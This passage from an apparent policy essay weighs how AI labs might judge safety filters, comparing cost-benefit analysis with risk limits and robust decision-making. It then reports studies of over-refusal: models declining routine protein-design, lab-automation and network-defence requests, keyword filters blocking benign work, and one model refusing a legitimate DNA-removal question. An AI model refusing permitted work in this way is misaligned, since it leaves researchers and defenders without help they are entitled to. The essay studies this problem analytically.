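Some specialists doubt that cost-benefit analysis is the right way to make these decisions. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) call it "poorly suited to safety-critical, high-uncertainty environments" and argue that it does not deal well with effects on public goods or with harms that can't be quantified.

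An even more basic difficulty, according to Carpenter and colleagues, is that nobody can list all the disasters AI might cause. A regulator worried that a new drug will damage the liver knows what liver damage looks like and has to estimate how often it will occur. With advanced AI, the worst outcome may be one nobody has imagined, so the 10 units of harm in the first example might leave out the largest harm.

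Other industries often set limits on risk instead. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between such limits, safety engineers use the principle that operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

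Limits reduce the need for benefit estimates but don't remove it. Whether another precaution is reasonably practicable depends on the burden it would impose, and much of the burden of an AI filter is the useful work it blocks.

Ziosi and colleagues also mention robust decision-making, in which planners look for an option that does acceptably well across many possible futures. This doesn't require anyone to say how likely each future is. For the filter in the first example, the net gain from adding it would be:

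| | Blocked work worth 2 | Blocked work worth 25 | Blocked work worth 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter prevents 10 units of harm | +8 | −15 | −30 |
| Filter prevents 1,000 units of harm | +998 | +975 | +960 |

At worst, a lab would lose 30 units by adding the filter and 998 by leaving it out. Adding it is the safer choice, but only because the blocked work can't be worth more than 40. If that work might be worth 5,000, the choice would no longer be clear. So a lab using this method still needs an upper limit on the benefit, though not a precise figure. Ziosi and colleagues caution that such methods are largely untested for advanced AI.

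The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes a middle position, according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. Where a catastrophe is possible, he asks regulators to achieve their aim by the least costly means, but not to show that a rule's benefits exceed its costs. This still requires some knowledge of a model's benefits, because a regulator choosing between two filters that would stop the same attacks needs to know how much useful work each would block.

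Carpenter and colleagues have doubts about listing the harms, but they think cost-benefit analysis "will be critical" if governments regulate AI, both for deploying the technology and for the regulation itself. They want one group to write detailed accounts of possible disasters and a separate group of insurers to estimate how likely and how costly each would be. An American terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. It asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta.

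Because the insurers don't write the stories, they are freer to assign a low probability to a vivid one. Carpenter and colleagues also warn against assigning an enormous loss to a single imagined event, because the risks could then outweigh any benefit. That reasoning is the reverse of McGinnis's argument, since it assumes a harm instead of a benefit.

The available estimates of harm are weak as well. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected harm from each type of attack as

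attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success,

and subtract the result without AI from the result with it. For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their success rates, and their figures for how much a more restricted release would help, are illustrative guesses. For biological weapons, they find the evidence too thin to support any number. They add that the calculation "does not determine release decisions". If such uncertainty ruled out benefit estimates, it would rule out many harm estimates too.

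### Evidence from needless refusals

If labs undervalue benefits, we would expect their safeguards to block a lot of useful work, as they do in biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 questions about protein design. The least strict model refused 0.1% of the time and the strictest 94.6%.

Models that refused more often weren't necessarily better at recognising danger. Weidener and colleagues scored models with Youden's J, essentially the refusal rate for risky questions minus the rate for harmless ones. A model that refuses 80% of risky questions and 10% of harmless ones scores 0.7, and one that refuses everything scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at refusing risky questions.

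LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of model and software. They refused between 7% and 74% of routine research tasks and between 1% and 62% of tasks that concealed a hazard, and nearly all refused the routine tasks more often. Many refusals came from filters that reacted to words such as "pathogen" before the model could process the request. Experts had made the test deliberately difficult by keeping obvious warning words out of the hazardous tasks, so the filters might still stop a less careful attacker.

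LatchBio makes software for biologists, so it would gain from fewer refusals. But NTI works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, and interviews in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) also suggest that safeguards often restrict beneficial uses.

Network defenders have had the same trouble. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which students protect live systems against professional attackers. The models refused or gave only vague help in 12.2% of all cases, and in 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack. Students who said they had permission got more refusals (21.8%) than those who didn't (11.6%), perhaps because attackers often make the same claim. These models date from 2024, and newer ones such as Opus 5.5 are much more helpful with legitimate security work.

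These studies are good evidence that filters are imprecise, but they do little to show that labs have made the wrong decisions. A lab that knew exactly what the blocked work was worth might still accept a 74% refusal rate if the filter prevented 1,000 units of harm. The danger is also more than theoretical, since Common Dreams reported in September that over eight months Anthropic had banned accounts in five cases of suspected dangerous research on highly contagious diseases.

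A needless refusal may also do the user little harm. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models about a method for removing human DNA from patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused. An open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek answered in three and a half minutes for five cents, and an expert gave its report a higher mark than the one from Anthropic's older Opus 5. A user who knew about the DeepSeek model would have lost only a few minutes. But if the question had been dangerous, the refusal would have delayed an attacker just as briefly. When a good substitute is readily available, a filter does less to hinder useful work and less to prevent harm.

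Testers have begun to score harmful answers and needless refusals together. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. Without the second part, a model that refused everything would come first. The index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests because it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

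Choosing any such weight means judging how much a blocked harmless request matters. A lab could test that judgment by giving a narrower filter to a random half of the biologists whose identity and work it has verified. After six months, it could compare how much progress the two groups had made on their projects.
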